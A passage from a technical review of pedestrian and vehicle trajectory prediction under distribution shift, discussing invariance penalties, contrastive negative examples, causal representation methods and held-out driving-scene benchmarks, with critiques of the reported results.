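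The theorem of Zhai and colleagues also applies to DRO, because DRO works by reweighting. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, using ordinary training, importance weighting and Group DRO, and all three converged to the same parameters. They also cite comparisons on real applications in which such methods mostly failed to improve on ordinary training. For large networks, the robust objective makes a difference only with substantial regularisation or early stopping.

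Invariance penalties, which Liu and colleagues favour for trajectory predictors, discourage a model from relying on relationships that vary between recording locations. They can help only if whatever will change in deployment already varies across the training locations.

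## Controlled pedestrian experiments and the training objectives they tested

Real locations differ in several ways at once, so Liu and colleagues ran two pedestrian experiments in which they controlled what changed. They added a misleading input to real recordings, and they varied how much distance simulated pedestrians keep from one another. Models with ordinary training performed poorly under both changes. The invariance penalty greatly reduced the damage from the misleading input but made no difference when the distance between pedestrians changed.

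### A planted noise reading

Liu and colleagues added a third input, representing the amount of observation noise, to the x and y coordinates of every pedestrian in ETH-UCY. They reasoned that people in crowds block the camera's view of one another, which makes measured positions noisier, and also step around one another, which bends their paths. High noise would then correlate with bent paths without causing them, and an update to the tracking software could change that correlation.

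The reading at step $t$ is

$$\sigma_t=\alpha(\gamma_t+1),\qquad \gamma_t=\lVert v_{t+8}-v_t\rVert^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the pedestrian's movement from step $t$ to step $t+1$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the cue. The training data came from four locations, with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The test data came from the fifth, with strengths from 1 to 64. The recorded positions were the same at every strength, so only the third input changed.

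This input is far more informative than a real noise estimate could be. The predictor observes steps 1 to 8 and forecasts steps 9 to 20, but $\gamma_1$ contains $v_9$, the movement from step 9 to step 10, and $\gamma_8$ contains $v_{16}$. If the experiment followed the published formula, every reading contained information about the future path, up to 3.6 seconds after the last observed position. Liu and colleagues count effects of future motion among their spurious features, but they describe this one as a measure of local curvature. Maximum-likelihood training was bound to make the predictor use this input, since it favors whatever predicts the recorded futures.

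The change in strength is not strictly covariate shift either. A man who walks in a straight line at a constant half a metre per step has a $\gamma_t$ of zero, so at strength 16 all his readings are 16. At strength 8, another man could walk the same way during the observed period, then turn round just after it and walk back. His velocity changes by one metre per step, so his $\gamma_t$ is 1 and his readings are also 16. The two men have identical inputs but then walk in opposite directions, so this is a conditional shift.

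At strength 64, the man walking straight has readings of 64. A pedestrian at strength 8 would have to change velocity by 6.6 metres per second to produce the same readings, so the training data contain no such inputs and cannot determine the right forecast for them. In a crowd, the problem is closer to covariate shift. Most people walk fairly straight, so the lowest reading in the scene is close to $\alpha$. An ideal model could use that reading to correct for $\alpha$, but it would have to do so outside the range it was trained on.

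Liu and colleagues used STGAT, a recurrent network that weighs the influence of each neighbour. With plain training, its ADE rose to about 3.0 metres at strength 64, roughly three times its error within the training range. In an example they plotted, the predicted paths became much shorter as the strength grew, perhaps because the network treated a high reading as a sign of a sharp change in velocity. The reading gives the size of the change but not its direction, and the average of paths that turn left, right and back is short.

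### How the invariance penalty works

The remedy comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposed looking for relationships that hold in every training environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines a data representation as yielding an invariant predictor if the same output stage, placed on top of it, achieves the lowest possible loss in every environment. In a trajectory predictor, the encoder $\phi$ produces the representation and the decoder $g$ is the output stage.

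Checking this exactly would require finding the best decoder for each location at every step of training. Liu and colleagues use a cheaper test. They keep the locations separate and calculate the average loss $R^e$ at each location $e$. Then they calculate the gradient of $R^e$ with respect to the decoder's parameters, which shows how the decoder would have to change to suit that location better. If the decoder is already the best one for the location, the gradient is zero. They add its squared length to the loss:

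$$\min_{\phi,g}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\Big[R^e(\phi,g)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R^e(\phi,g)\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the set of training locations and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

A model with two coefficients shows why this can suppress the planted cue. The model predicts a quantity $y$ with mean zero from a single reading $s=\alpha y$. The encoder multiplies the reading by $a$ and the decoder multiplies the result by $w$, so the prediction is $wa\alpha y$. The best value of $wa$ is therefore $1/\alpha$, which differs between the four locations. If $y$ has the same variance at all four, least squares on the merged data gives $wa\approx 0.18$. This removes about two-thirds of the squared error in training, but at $\alpha=64$ the prediction is $11.3y$, an error about ten times as large as $y$.

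The gradient at location $e$ is

$$\frac{\partial R^e}{\partial w}=-2a\alpha_e(1-wa\alpha_e)\,\mathbb E[y^2].$$

It is zero at all four locations only if $a=0$, meaning the encoder discards the reading. A large enough $\lambda$ therefore pushes training towards ignoring the cue, which raises the error in familiar conditions.

If the strength had been 8 at every training location, $wa=1/8$ would have made all the gradients zero, and the penalty would have had no effect. Liu and colleagues used four different strengths, which gave the method the variation it needs. A network can also reduce its penalty without relying any less on the cue, because halving $a$ and doubling $w$ halves the gradient but leaves every prediction unchanged. *CARE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in a related method by calculating the gradient at a fixed output stage.

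### How well the penalty suppressed the cue

Liu and colleagues found that the penalty made the forecasts much less sensitive to the strength of the cue, and that larger values of $\lambda$ gave more robust models. In *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting*, Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the code Liu and colleagues had published. The table gives their ADE results in metres.

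| Training method | Strength 8 | Strength 16 | Strength 32 | Strength 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=3$ | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Penalty, $\lambda=5$ | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 |

The rerun reproduced the main result, but it shared code and the planted cue with the original, so it is a weaker check than an independent experiment. Most of the plain model's loss of accuracy occurred at the first doubling beyond the training range, where a straight walker's readings match those of someone who turned round in the training data. The penalty prevented nearly all of that loss, but increased the error at strength 8 by 0.11 to 0.18 metres.

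The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the shift. Liu and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 100 and found the lowest error with $\lambda=5$ at shift strength 32 and with $\lambda=3$ at strength 64. A developer who doesn't know what will change after deployment has no obvious way to choose $\lambda$, because no penalty works best on scenes like the training data.

### When walking styles change

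For their other experiment, Liu and colleagues used ORCA, a program that steers many people past one another without collisions, to simulate pedestrians crossing a circle. In the training data, the pedestrians stayed at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres apart, with 10,000 paths for each distance. The test data included the new distances 0.4 and 0.6 metres, and another test went up to 0.8. The predictor was a simple feedforward network, a variant of the pedestrian model PECNet. The table shows the average ADE in metres over five training runs.

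| Training method | Training distances | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.309 |
| Penalty | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| Style module | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.242 |
| Penalty and style module | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.221 |

With plain training, the predictor performed well at 0.4 metres, which lies between distances in the training data. Its error rose by 70% at 0.6 metres, and the penalty did not reduce this increase.

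Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty tends to remove whatever varies between environments, including styles that affect how people walk. The planted reading was worth discarding, but the preferred distance affects the future path, and a model without it cannot forecast accurately. There may also be a simpler reason. The penalty barely changed the error at the training distances, from 0.113 to 0.115, whereas removing a style that the plain model used well would have raised it. The plain model was therefore probably not using the style much. Before two people meet, their paths may not show how much room they will give each other, in which case a change in style is a conditional shift.

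The style module supplies the missing information. Besides the past path $x$, the predictor receives $o$, one or more longer recordings from the same environment in which people have already passed one another. It then calculates

$$z=\phi(x),\qquad c=\psi(o),\qquad \hat y=g\big(z+f(z,c)\big),$$

where $\psi$ is a second encoder that summarises the style as $c$, and $f$ is a small network that adjusts the forecast to suit it. Liu and colleagues first train $\phi$ and $g$ with the invariance penalty. Next they train $\psi$ with a contrastive loss, which draws the summaries of scenes from the same environment together and pushes those from different environments apart. Finally they freeze $\phi$ and train the remaining parts jointly.

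At 0.6 metres, the module alone accounted for 0.080 of the 0.085 metres by which the full method improved on plain training. Adding the penalty reduced the error from 0.112 to 0.107, a difference about the same size as the spread between training runs, which was 0.004 with the module alone and 0.007 with both. At 0.8 metres the penalty contributed somewhat more, 0.021, with a spread of 0.020 for each configuration. The plain model did not receive the extra recordings, so the comparison measures the value of knowing the local style more than the effect of the training objective. Even with those recordings, the error at 0.6 metres was well above the error at the training distances.

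A separate module also reduces the data needed to adapt a model. Updating only $f$ with two batches of 64 examples from the new style gave the same accuracy as updating the entire model with five batches. With a single batch, updating $\psi$, $f$ and $g$ together made the forecasts worse on average. Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains real recordings that they divided by type of road user and average speed.

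They also tried correcting each forecast as it was made. The style encoder compares the predicted path with a reference scene, and the program adjusts the model's internal features to bring their styles closer together. Three rounds of adjustment further reduced the error. A reference scene with the wrong style moved the forecast towards that style, so the method depends on choosing suitable reference scenes.

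### The unmodified recordings

Liu and colleagues report one test on ETH-UCY without any planted cue, with the hotel location held out. Over five training runs, the ADE was 0.536 ± 0.015 metres with plain training and 0.457 ± 0.054 metres with the penalty, a 15% improvement. The FDE fell from 1.088 ± 0.039 to 0.918 ± 0.098 metres.

If the spreads are standard deviations, the difference in ADE is about three standard errors, so chance variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. But repeated runs on the same held-out location cannot show how much the benefit varies from place to place, and this is only one of the five held-out tests that ETH-UCY allows. The spread with the penalty was also more than three times that of plain training. It is reasonable to conclude that the penalty helped at hotel, but too early to say that it helps in new places generally.

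### Subtracting the influence of the surroundings

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis*, started from the same concern, that a model learns accidental connections between surroundings and paths. If most people at the crossroads in the training data turn left, a model may predict left turns at every crossroads. Their method makes two predictions for each pedestrian. One uses the person's own history $h$ and the surroundings $u$ as usual. The other keeps $u$ but replaces the encoded history with a neutral value $h'$, such as a vector of zeros. The final forecast is the difference,

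$$\hat y=F(h,u)-F(h',u),$$

and the network learns to make this difference match the recorded future.

Suppose $F$ is the sum of a part that depends only on the history, a part $B(u)$ that depends only on the surroundings, and a part $C(h,u)$ that depends on both. The subtraction cancels $B(u)$, so the surroundings cannot add the same left turn to everyone's path. It does not cancel $C(h,u)$, so a spurious rule such as "people who approach this crossroads slowly turn left" can survive.

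On ETH-UCY, Chen and colleagues reduced STGAT's average ADE from 0.47 to 0.40 metres, measured on the best of 20 predicted paths. They obtained the 0.47 by running STGAT's public code themselves. The published figure was 0.43, which would make the gain 0.03 metres instead of 0.07. They also reduced the ADE of Social-STGCNN, a convolutional predictor, from 0.45 to 0.43 metres, compared with a published figure of 0.44.

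The method did little against the planted noise reading. Liu and colleagues measured an ADE of about 2.5 metres at strength 64, and Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues measured 2.68 in their rerun, the same as plain training. This may be because Liu and colleagues fed the reading into $h$, the part of STGAT that encodes each person's own movement. Chen and colleagues treat $h$ as trustworthy and use the subtraction to remove biases from $u$.

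### Training on invented mistakes

Recorded pedestrians almost never collide, so a predictor has almost no examples of what to avoid. Liu, Yan and Alahi (2020), in *Social NCE*, point out that this matters most when a model builds on its own earlier predictions. If a small error brings two people slightly too close, the next prediction starts from a situation that careful walkers never reach, and the errors accumulate. The model's inputs therefore shift even though the location has not changed.

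Their remedy is to invent the missing examples. For each pedestrian they place eight false positions around the future location of every neighbour, 0.2 metres away. With five neighbours, this gives 40 places where the pedestrian should not be. One small network turns the encoded history into a vector $q$, and another turns the true future position into $k^+$ and the false ones into $k^-_1,\dots,k^-_N$. For a single time step, the training loss is

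$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k^{+}/\tau)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(q\cdot k^{-}_n/\tau)},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual squared error or NLL and $\tau$ is a constant. The added term is small when $q$ points in nearly the same direction as the true position's vector and away from the false ones. The history encoder therefore has to retain the information needed to recognise a collision.

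On ETH-UCY, the share of test cases with colliding predictions fell from 4.70% to 2.96% for Social-STGCNN, a 37% reduction, and from 1.37% to 0.93% for Trajectron++, a 32% reduction. Liu, Yan and Alahi report the Trajectron++ reduction as 45.7% because they average the percentage reductions at the five locations. On Trajnet++, another benchmark, two other predictors had 16 to 18% fewer collisions. The final displacement error barely changed in any of these tests. Small sideways adjustments can prevent a collision without bringing the forecast much closer to the recorded path, so a benchmark that measures only distance would not have shown the improvement.

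The benefit depends on how the false examples are chosen. In a simulation where a robot learned to cross a crowd by imitation, it collided in 11.1% of trials with ordinary training and in 3.4% when training included the invented collisions. When Liu, Yan and Alahi drew the false positions at random, the rate was 18.6%. Random positions carry no information about personal space, and some are places where the robot could reasonably have gone.

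Zhu, Zahran and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Forecasting with Unlikelihood Training in Continuous Space*, apply the idea of negative examples directly to the predicted probabilities. They observed that good driving predictors still gave high probability to paths that crossed the road boundary. Maximum likelihood discourages this only weakly. An otherwise perfect model that puts 5% of its probability on impossible paths loses about 0.05 nats per example. Unlikelihood training adds a term that lowers the probability of predicted paths that conflict with the map or with other road users. On nuScenes and Argoverse, it prevented up to 56% of such conflicts and improved accuracy by up to 9%, though typical gains are presumably smaller.

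Later work has extended both approaches. *ECAM* (2025) adapts the contrastive loss to fixed obstacles by using a map to generate false positions next to walls and similar objects. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) penalises off-road and wrong-way paths and, unlike a best-of-K loss, applies the penalties to all the predicted paths. Liu, Yan and Alahi argue that such penalties stop working once a model fits its training data, because its predictions there no longer break any rules. Their own method uses invented collisions, which remain available as examples throughout training.

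All these objectives add knowledge that the recordings lack, such as the fact that two people can't stand in the same place or that cars stay on the road. Such rules hold in nearly every city, so they have a good chance of helping under a shift, but they don't help with changes that no rule covers. Liu and colleagues make a related point in favour of the invariance penalty, which is that good negative examples are hard to design for long sequences of movement.

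### A generative model of causes

Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues reran the planted-cue test to evaluate their method, generative causal representation learning (GCRL). They assume that two sets of hidden features influence both the past and the future path. $Z$ represents what is common to all environments, such as physical laws, and $S$ what varies between them, such as walking style. The method infers both from the observed path, then uses them to reconstruct that path and predict the future path. During training, $Z$ has to follow one distribution shared by all environments, while $S$ follows a mixture with a separate component for each environment.

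The aim is to predict the effect of the past path $x$ on the future in environment $e$, free of the influence that $S$ and $Z$ have on both:

$$p(y\mid do(x),e)=\iint p(y\mid x,s,z)\,p(s\mid e)\,p(z)\,ds\,dz.$$

The notation $do(x)$ means that someone sets the past path instead of observing it. The formula averages over all styles in the environment, whatever the person's path, but in practice the program averages over features inferred from the path, $q(s\mid x)$ and $q(z\mid x)$. If those inferences are accurate, the result is the ordinary prediction $p(y\mid x)$, so the causal formula alone does not explain why GCRL should be more robust.

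In the planted-cue test, GCRL's ADE was 0.97 metres at every cue strength from 8 to 64. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues attribute this to reconstructing the input, which they believe filters out the noise. A plain predictor that never received the third input would also have a constant error. It would be the natural baseline for all these methods, but the published comparisons do not include one, so it is unclear whether GCRL achieved more than deleting the misleading input would.

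On the simulated walking styles, GCRL had an average ADE 8.8% lower than the method of Liu and colleagues. This ADE was measured on the best of 100 sampled paths, and sampling more paths lowers it even if the model is no better. GCRL was insensitive to changes in distance within the training range but needed fine-tuning beyond it. After fine-tuning on a few batches, its error was on average 34.3% lower than the earlier method's.

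It is also doubtful whether $Z$ captures anything as definite as physical laws. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues trained the model five times and checked whether the features from different runs matched after a linear transformation and a shift. The correlation was 0.956 for $S$ but only 0.049 for $Z$. At a distance of 0.6 metres, using only $Z$ gave an ADE of 0.105, compared with 0.087 for the full model and 0.219 for $S$ alone. The features in $Z$ were clearly useful, but each run learned different ones. The researchers suggest that paths alone contain too little information, and that the model would need images of the surroundings to learn how people avoid obstacles.

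### Doubts about invariance penalties

Outside traffic research, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical form of the penalty can miss simple invariant relationships, even in problems closely modelled on those that motivated the method. Training with the penalty can then do worse in new environments than plain training. They trace the failure to the gap between the full principle and the simplified gradient test, and they found the method extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) adds that a non-linear model can nearly satisfy the penalty in training and still behave like a plainly trained one in sufficiently different environments.

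Kamath and colleagues also found that the penalty can select a poor predictor even when it identifies the right relationships, because the loss differs between environments. Something similar could easily happen with pedestrians, because people outside a station are harder to predict than people on a pavement. A model that outputs a probability distribution has to represent this difference. If the input does not show which place the person is in, no single decoder can be the best in both places, even when the average path for a given input is the same.

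The result can also depend on the optimisation method. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two ways of imposing the same constraint on a regression problem. Plain training gave a test error of 1.37, and an ideal model that used only the invariant relationship gave 0.46. Adding the constraint as a penalty gave an error of 1.00 in both training and testing. An augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight of the constraint during training, gave a test error of 0.62.

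Most of the wider evidence concerns classification. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, note that studies of spurious correlations have largely neglected continuous outputs, such as future positions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests invariant risk minimisation with cues planted in text, and distinguishes cues by their origin. The label may generate the cue, a hidden third factor may influence both, or the selection of examples may connect them. The noise reading that Liu and colleagues planted is of the first type, because they calculated it from the future path. They describe crowd density as the second type, since the surroundings influence both the number of people and how they walk. A training method that handles the noise reading may therefore not handle crowd density.

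Newer trajectory methods try to remove misleading information without losing useful information. CILF, as described in Wang and colleagues' survey of motion prediction, divides the features that vary between environments into useful and spurious ones. It trains the model to predict well with the useful features and badly with the spurious ones, and it discards the spurious ones when making forecasts. *CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) separates the features of driving scenes in a similar way. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) explains that this method replaces the supposedly spurious features with random samples during training and teaches the model to give the same forecast regardless. *Beyond Patterns* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) looks for spurious correlations separately in the spatial and temporal parts of a scene.

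The recent test by Gao and colleagues is the most informative about the penalty. Their model predicts whether a road user will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. They divided the recordings by rainfall and time of day, and applied a gradient penalty similar to the one above while the model learned to represent the paths. Accuracy was 84.0% on an ordinary test set and 80.6% on a held-out combination of rainfall and time of day. When they tested the components separately, training the model to fill in missing parts of a path produced the largest gain in accuracy on the held-out conditions. The complete method gave the best-calibrated probabilities on those conditions, but Gao and colleagues do not treat the penalty as evidence that the model learned invariant relationships.

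### From causes to frequency

Deliberately introduced shifts are good evidence about causes. In the noise experiment, the people, their past positions and their true futures were identical at every strength, so the rise in error must have come from the third input. The simulated crowds likewise differed only in the distance people kept. These experiments show that a network trained in the usual way can depend heavily on a cue that later becomes misleading, and that a walking style missing from the training data can cause large errors that an invariance penalty does not correct. They leave open whether either mechanism explains the errors of a normal predictor in a new city.

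Real sensor noise usually affects the positions themselves. *NATRA Noise Agnostic Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Noisy Observations* (2025) reports that four recent pedestrian predictors all became less accurate when the researchers added random noise to the observed positions. Such noise destroys information about the path. Liu and colleagues left the positions intact and changed only a number that described them, so a penalty that trains the model to ignore that number would not recover the information lost to sensor noise.

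Whether a remedy is worthwhile also depends on how often the shift occurs. In the rerun of the planted-cue test, the penalty with $\lambda=3$ raised the error at strength 8 from 0.80 to 0.91 metres and lowered it at strength 16 from 2.15 to 0.99. If a fraction $q$ of scenes in deployment had strength 16 and the rest had strength 8, the average errors would be $0.80+1.35q$ for plain training and $0.91+0.08q$ with the penalty. The penalty would therefore give a lower average error once $q$ exceeded about 9%. Liu and colleagues chose the strengths to make the effect visible, so $q$ cannot be estimated from their experiment. Estimating it would require records of how often real sensors, tracking software and crowds change in this way.

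## Driving tests that alter or re-split recorded scenes

Driving datasets are large enough that researchers can test predictors on real traffic and still control what changes. Some edit the recorded scenes, for example by deleting cars, which isolates the effect of the edit but may produce traffic that would never occur. Others keep one kind of scene out of training and then test on it. Those scenes are real, but they may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

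### Deleting irrelevant road users

A parked car across the street should not affect where a driver goes next, so deleting it should not change the forecast. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waymo recordings. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user that influenced the recording car. The researchers deleted all road users that none of the five had marked, an average of 87% per scene. The predictors then forecast the recording car's path.

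MultiPath++, one of three predictors in the test, had an average minADE$_6$ of 0.376 metres on the original scenes and 0.395 on the edited ones, an increase of 5%. Changes in individual scenes were larger, but they partly cancelled out in the average because deletion improved the forecast in 43% of scenes. The mean absolute change per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. If every forecast changed, errors rose by about 14 centimetres on average in the scenes that got worse and fell by about as much in the others. Across all versions of the three predictors, the mean absolute change was 25 to 38% of the original error. In a few scenes, the error changed by more than a metre.

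Much of this effect may occur because the edited scenes are so empty. Streets without parked cars or distant traffic are presumably rare in the training data. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the mean absolute change across models fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones instead produced a change of 0.145 metres, so the predictors do distinguish between the two groups to some extent. The researchers also suspect overfitting. They found that some forecasts broke the road rules after deletion, as if the model had been using other cars to infer where the road was.

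A road user can also be irrelevant to the driver but informative to a predictor. For a queue of five cars, labellers were told to mark only the car directly in front. But if the first car in the queue brakes, the recording car will soon slow down too. Deleting the first car removes real information, so some change in the forecast is justified.

Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one model's mean absolute change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and its error on the original scenes from 0.900 to 0.819.

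Newer predictors seem less sensitive, though they still react. *Super Agents and Confounders* reports changes of 12.7% for MTR, a transformer-based predictor, and 17.0% for EDA. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues measured about 20% for MTR, so the figure depends on the set-up.

Models with the same design and data also learn to rely on different neighbours, which is more worrying. *Super Agents and Confounders* describes five copies of the predictor QEANet, trained on nuScenes from different random starting points. The copies agreed hardly more often than chance on which road users improved the forecast, although each copy was consistent with itself. One would expect this if the training data leave the influence of many neighbours undetermined.

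QEANet's minADE$_{10}$ was 1.053 metres with all neighbours, 1.116 with none and 0.961 with only the helpful ones. The last figure is too optimistic as a target, because the researchers used the recorded future to identify the helpful neighbours. On Waymo data, neighbours were useful to MTR on the whole, since its error was 0.700 metres with all of them and 0.893 with none. Removing the unhelpful ones reduced the error only to 0.695 metres.

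The remedy in the same work limits how much the forecast can draw on the neighbours. Let $h$ be the person's or car's own past, $u$ the neighbours, $y$ the future, and $t$ a compressed summary of the neighbours. Training minimises

$$-I(y;t\mid h)+\beta\,I(u;t\mid h),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another once $h$ is known. The summary has to help predict the future while retaining as little as possible about the neighbours. It lowered MTR's sensitivity to deletion from 12.7 to 11.6% and EDA's from 17.0 to 14.8%, but it did not make MTR better at recognising which road users were relevant.

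### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, edited the road itself. With $s_x$ measured forwards from the car and $s_y$ sideways, they moved each point of the map by

$$(s_x,\;s_y)\;\rightarrow\;\big(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-b)\big),$$

where $f$ is zero for negative values and $b$ is 5 metres, so the road changes only from 5 metres ahead. The function $f$ produces a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples. For ripples, $f(s)=\gamma_1(1-\cos 2\pi\gamma_2 s)$. With $\gamma_1=6$ and $\gamma_2=0.017$, the road swings 12 metres sideways and back every 59 metres.

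A car can follow such a road only if its speed does not exceed $v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $R$ is the radius of the tightest bend, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, which they set to 0.7. The tightest bend in the ripple example has a radius of about 14.6 metres, so the limit is 10 metres per second. If the observed car was faster, they slowed its past motion to the limit.

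For each scene, a program tried 60 settings for bending the road and kept the one that put the most predicted points off the road. Paths from three predictors trained on the original Argoverse dataset left the road in 1 to 2% of unedited scenes. On the bent roads, the figures were 63% (WIMP), 66% (LaneGCN) and 82% (DATF). A rule-based model that follows the lane centre within physical limits stayed on the road.

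These rates measure the share of scenes in which some bend in the road can cause a failure, so they are weak evidence of how often failures would occur on real roads. With the gentlest bends, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 8% of scenes. The test also allows speeds up to the point where the tyres begin to slide, whereas ordinary drivers take bends more slowly and brake beforehand. The rule-based model shows that a car could follow the bent roads, but not that people would approach them at those speeds.

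To show that such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for the closest matches and found real places where LaneGCN's forecast also left the road. They suspect that in most training scenes the past path already indicates the future one, so training does little to make the model use the map. The past path gives no such indication when a bend begins just ahead of the car. Further training on a mixture of original and bent scenes reduced LaneGCN's failure rate from 66% to 46% without increasing its error on ordinary scenes.

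### Small changes to observed paths

Random errors in the observed positions had little effect in the driving tests. *Super Agents and Confounders* reports that Gaussian noise at two strengths changed the minADE$_{10}$ of two nuScenes predictors by 0.75 to 2.1% on average.

Deliberately chosen errors do far more damage. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used an optimiser with access to the network's internals to find the small changes to past paths that most increased the forecast error. The minADE$_6$ rose from 0.712 to 0.879 metres for Forecast-MAE, a strong Argoverse 2 predictor, and from 0.701 to 0.841 metres for their own model, CaDeT. A faulty sensor is very unlikely to produce such changes, so these results are more relevant to attacks than to ordinary deployment.

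The robustness scores published for this test are unreliable. They use a mean absolute change of 0.087 metres for CaDeT, but the mean changed by 0.140 metres, and a mean absolute change cannot be smaller than the change in the mean.

### Holding out part of the Waymo data

The broadest comparison of held-out scenes is ControlledShifts, the benchmark by Navarro and colleagues. They split the same Waymo scenes in four ways, each time using 70% for training, 15% for validation on familiar scenes and 15% for testing. One split was random. The other test sets contained

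- the scenes with the most **background agents**, meaning road users that the *Causal Agents* labellers had not marked, which the researchers then deleted from the test scenes;
- the scenes with the highest **safety-relevance** scores, in which several road users might cross the recording car's path;
- the most distinctive **road layouts**, which a program found by converting each map into a graph of connected lanes and grouping similar graphs.

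They trained four predictors that use maps and neighbours, and a small baseline network that receives only the recording car's own past path. The table gives the change in minFDE$_6$ from familiar to held-out scenes.

| Predictor | Random split | Background agents | Safety-relevant | Road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
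| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Mean of all five | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |

Excluding the baseline, the means for the three deliberate shifts are about 23, 13 and 17%. On the safety-relevant scenes, predicted paths also came within 0.25 metres of another road user's recorded path 26% more often, on average across all five models. The number of background agents therefore had the largest effect on distance errors, and safety relevance had the largest effect on collisions.

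### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues condense these results into two scores. For each error measure $m$, they divide a reference error by the model's error, once on familiar scenes and once on held-out ones. They take the geometric mean of the two ratios and average over the five error measures:

$$r=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}.$$

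The quality score measures how much better a model is than the baseline, a network without map or neighbour inputs. On the road-layout split, for example, the baseline's final error was 2.96 times Wayformer's on familiar scenes and 2.62 times on unfamiliar ones, which gives a value of 2.78 for final error. The stability score compares each model with its own results on the random split.

Averaged over the three deliberate shifts, the scores are as follows.

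| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are almost opposite. A weak model can be stable without being useful because it has little accuracy to lose. For a developer choosing a predictor, the error on the held-out scenes matters more than the size of the drop in accuracy. Wayformer's final error on unseen road layouts was 2.9 metres, compared with 7.7 metres for the more stable baseline.

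The stability score can also stay high when a model's performance declines. MTR scores 0.991 on the background-agent split even though its final error rose by 21%. The score is high because MTR's collision rate fell sharply, presumably because the researchers had deleted many of the road users it could have hit. Its average over the other four measures is only about 0.93.

Each model was also trained only once per split. The baseline had a final error of about 10.6 metres on both parts of the random split, but only 8.0 and 7.7 metres on the two parts of the road-layout split. Both splits divide the same collection of scenes, so the two parts of the road-layout split cannot both be much easier than the collection as a whole. The baseline must therefore have learned better on the road-layout split. Wayformer's errors were instead lower on the random split, at 2.3 metres, than on the two parts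 of the road-layout split, at 2.7 and 2.9 metres. These differences may come partly from the choice of training scenes and partly from chance, and repeated training would be needed to tell them apart.

The stability score relies on comparisons between separately trained networks, which are therefore doubtful. The gap between errors on familiar and held-out scenes is more reliable evidence, because both errors come from the same trained network. Four different models are unlikely to show increases of 20% by chance, but the difference between MTR's 10.6% and Wayformer's 11.5% could easily be due to chance.

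### Harder scenes or unfamiliar ones

The baseline gives a rough estimate of how much of each gap comes from harder scenes. It takes no neighbours or maps as input, so unfamiliar ones cannot affect its predictions, and a rise in its error probably means that the car's own motion has become harder to extrapolate. Dividing the average change of the four full models by the baseline's change leaves an excess of about 10% for background agents, 10% for safety-relevant scenes and 23% for road layouts. By this measure, difficulty accounts for about half of the gap for background agents and none of the gap for road layouts.

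In the road-layout test, the held-out roads were mostly long, simple corridors, on which the baseline improved and every full model got worse. Unfamiliarity with these roads would explain the result, but higher speeds might too. The baseline has no map showing the turnings, so it makes large errors at junctions and does better on straight roads. A model with a map already handles many turnings, and most of its remaining error may be in how far a car travels. If cars travel faster in the corridors, that error grows even for a model trained on many such roads.

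A direct test would keep the held-out scenes fixed and compare a model trained on similar scenes with one that was not. The published comparisons do not do this, because the random split has a different test set.

In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes for safety relevance, using features such as acceleration and time to collision. They also calculated what would have happened if each road user had continued along the lane at the same speed, so that a scene counts as risky even if someone braked in time. They held out the highest-scoring 20% of scenes.

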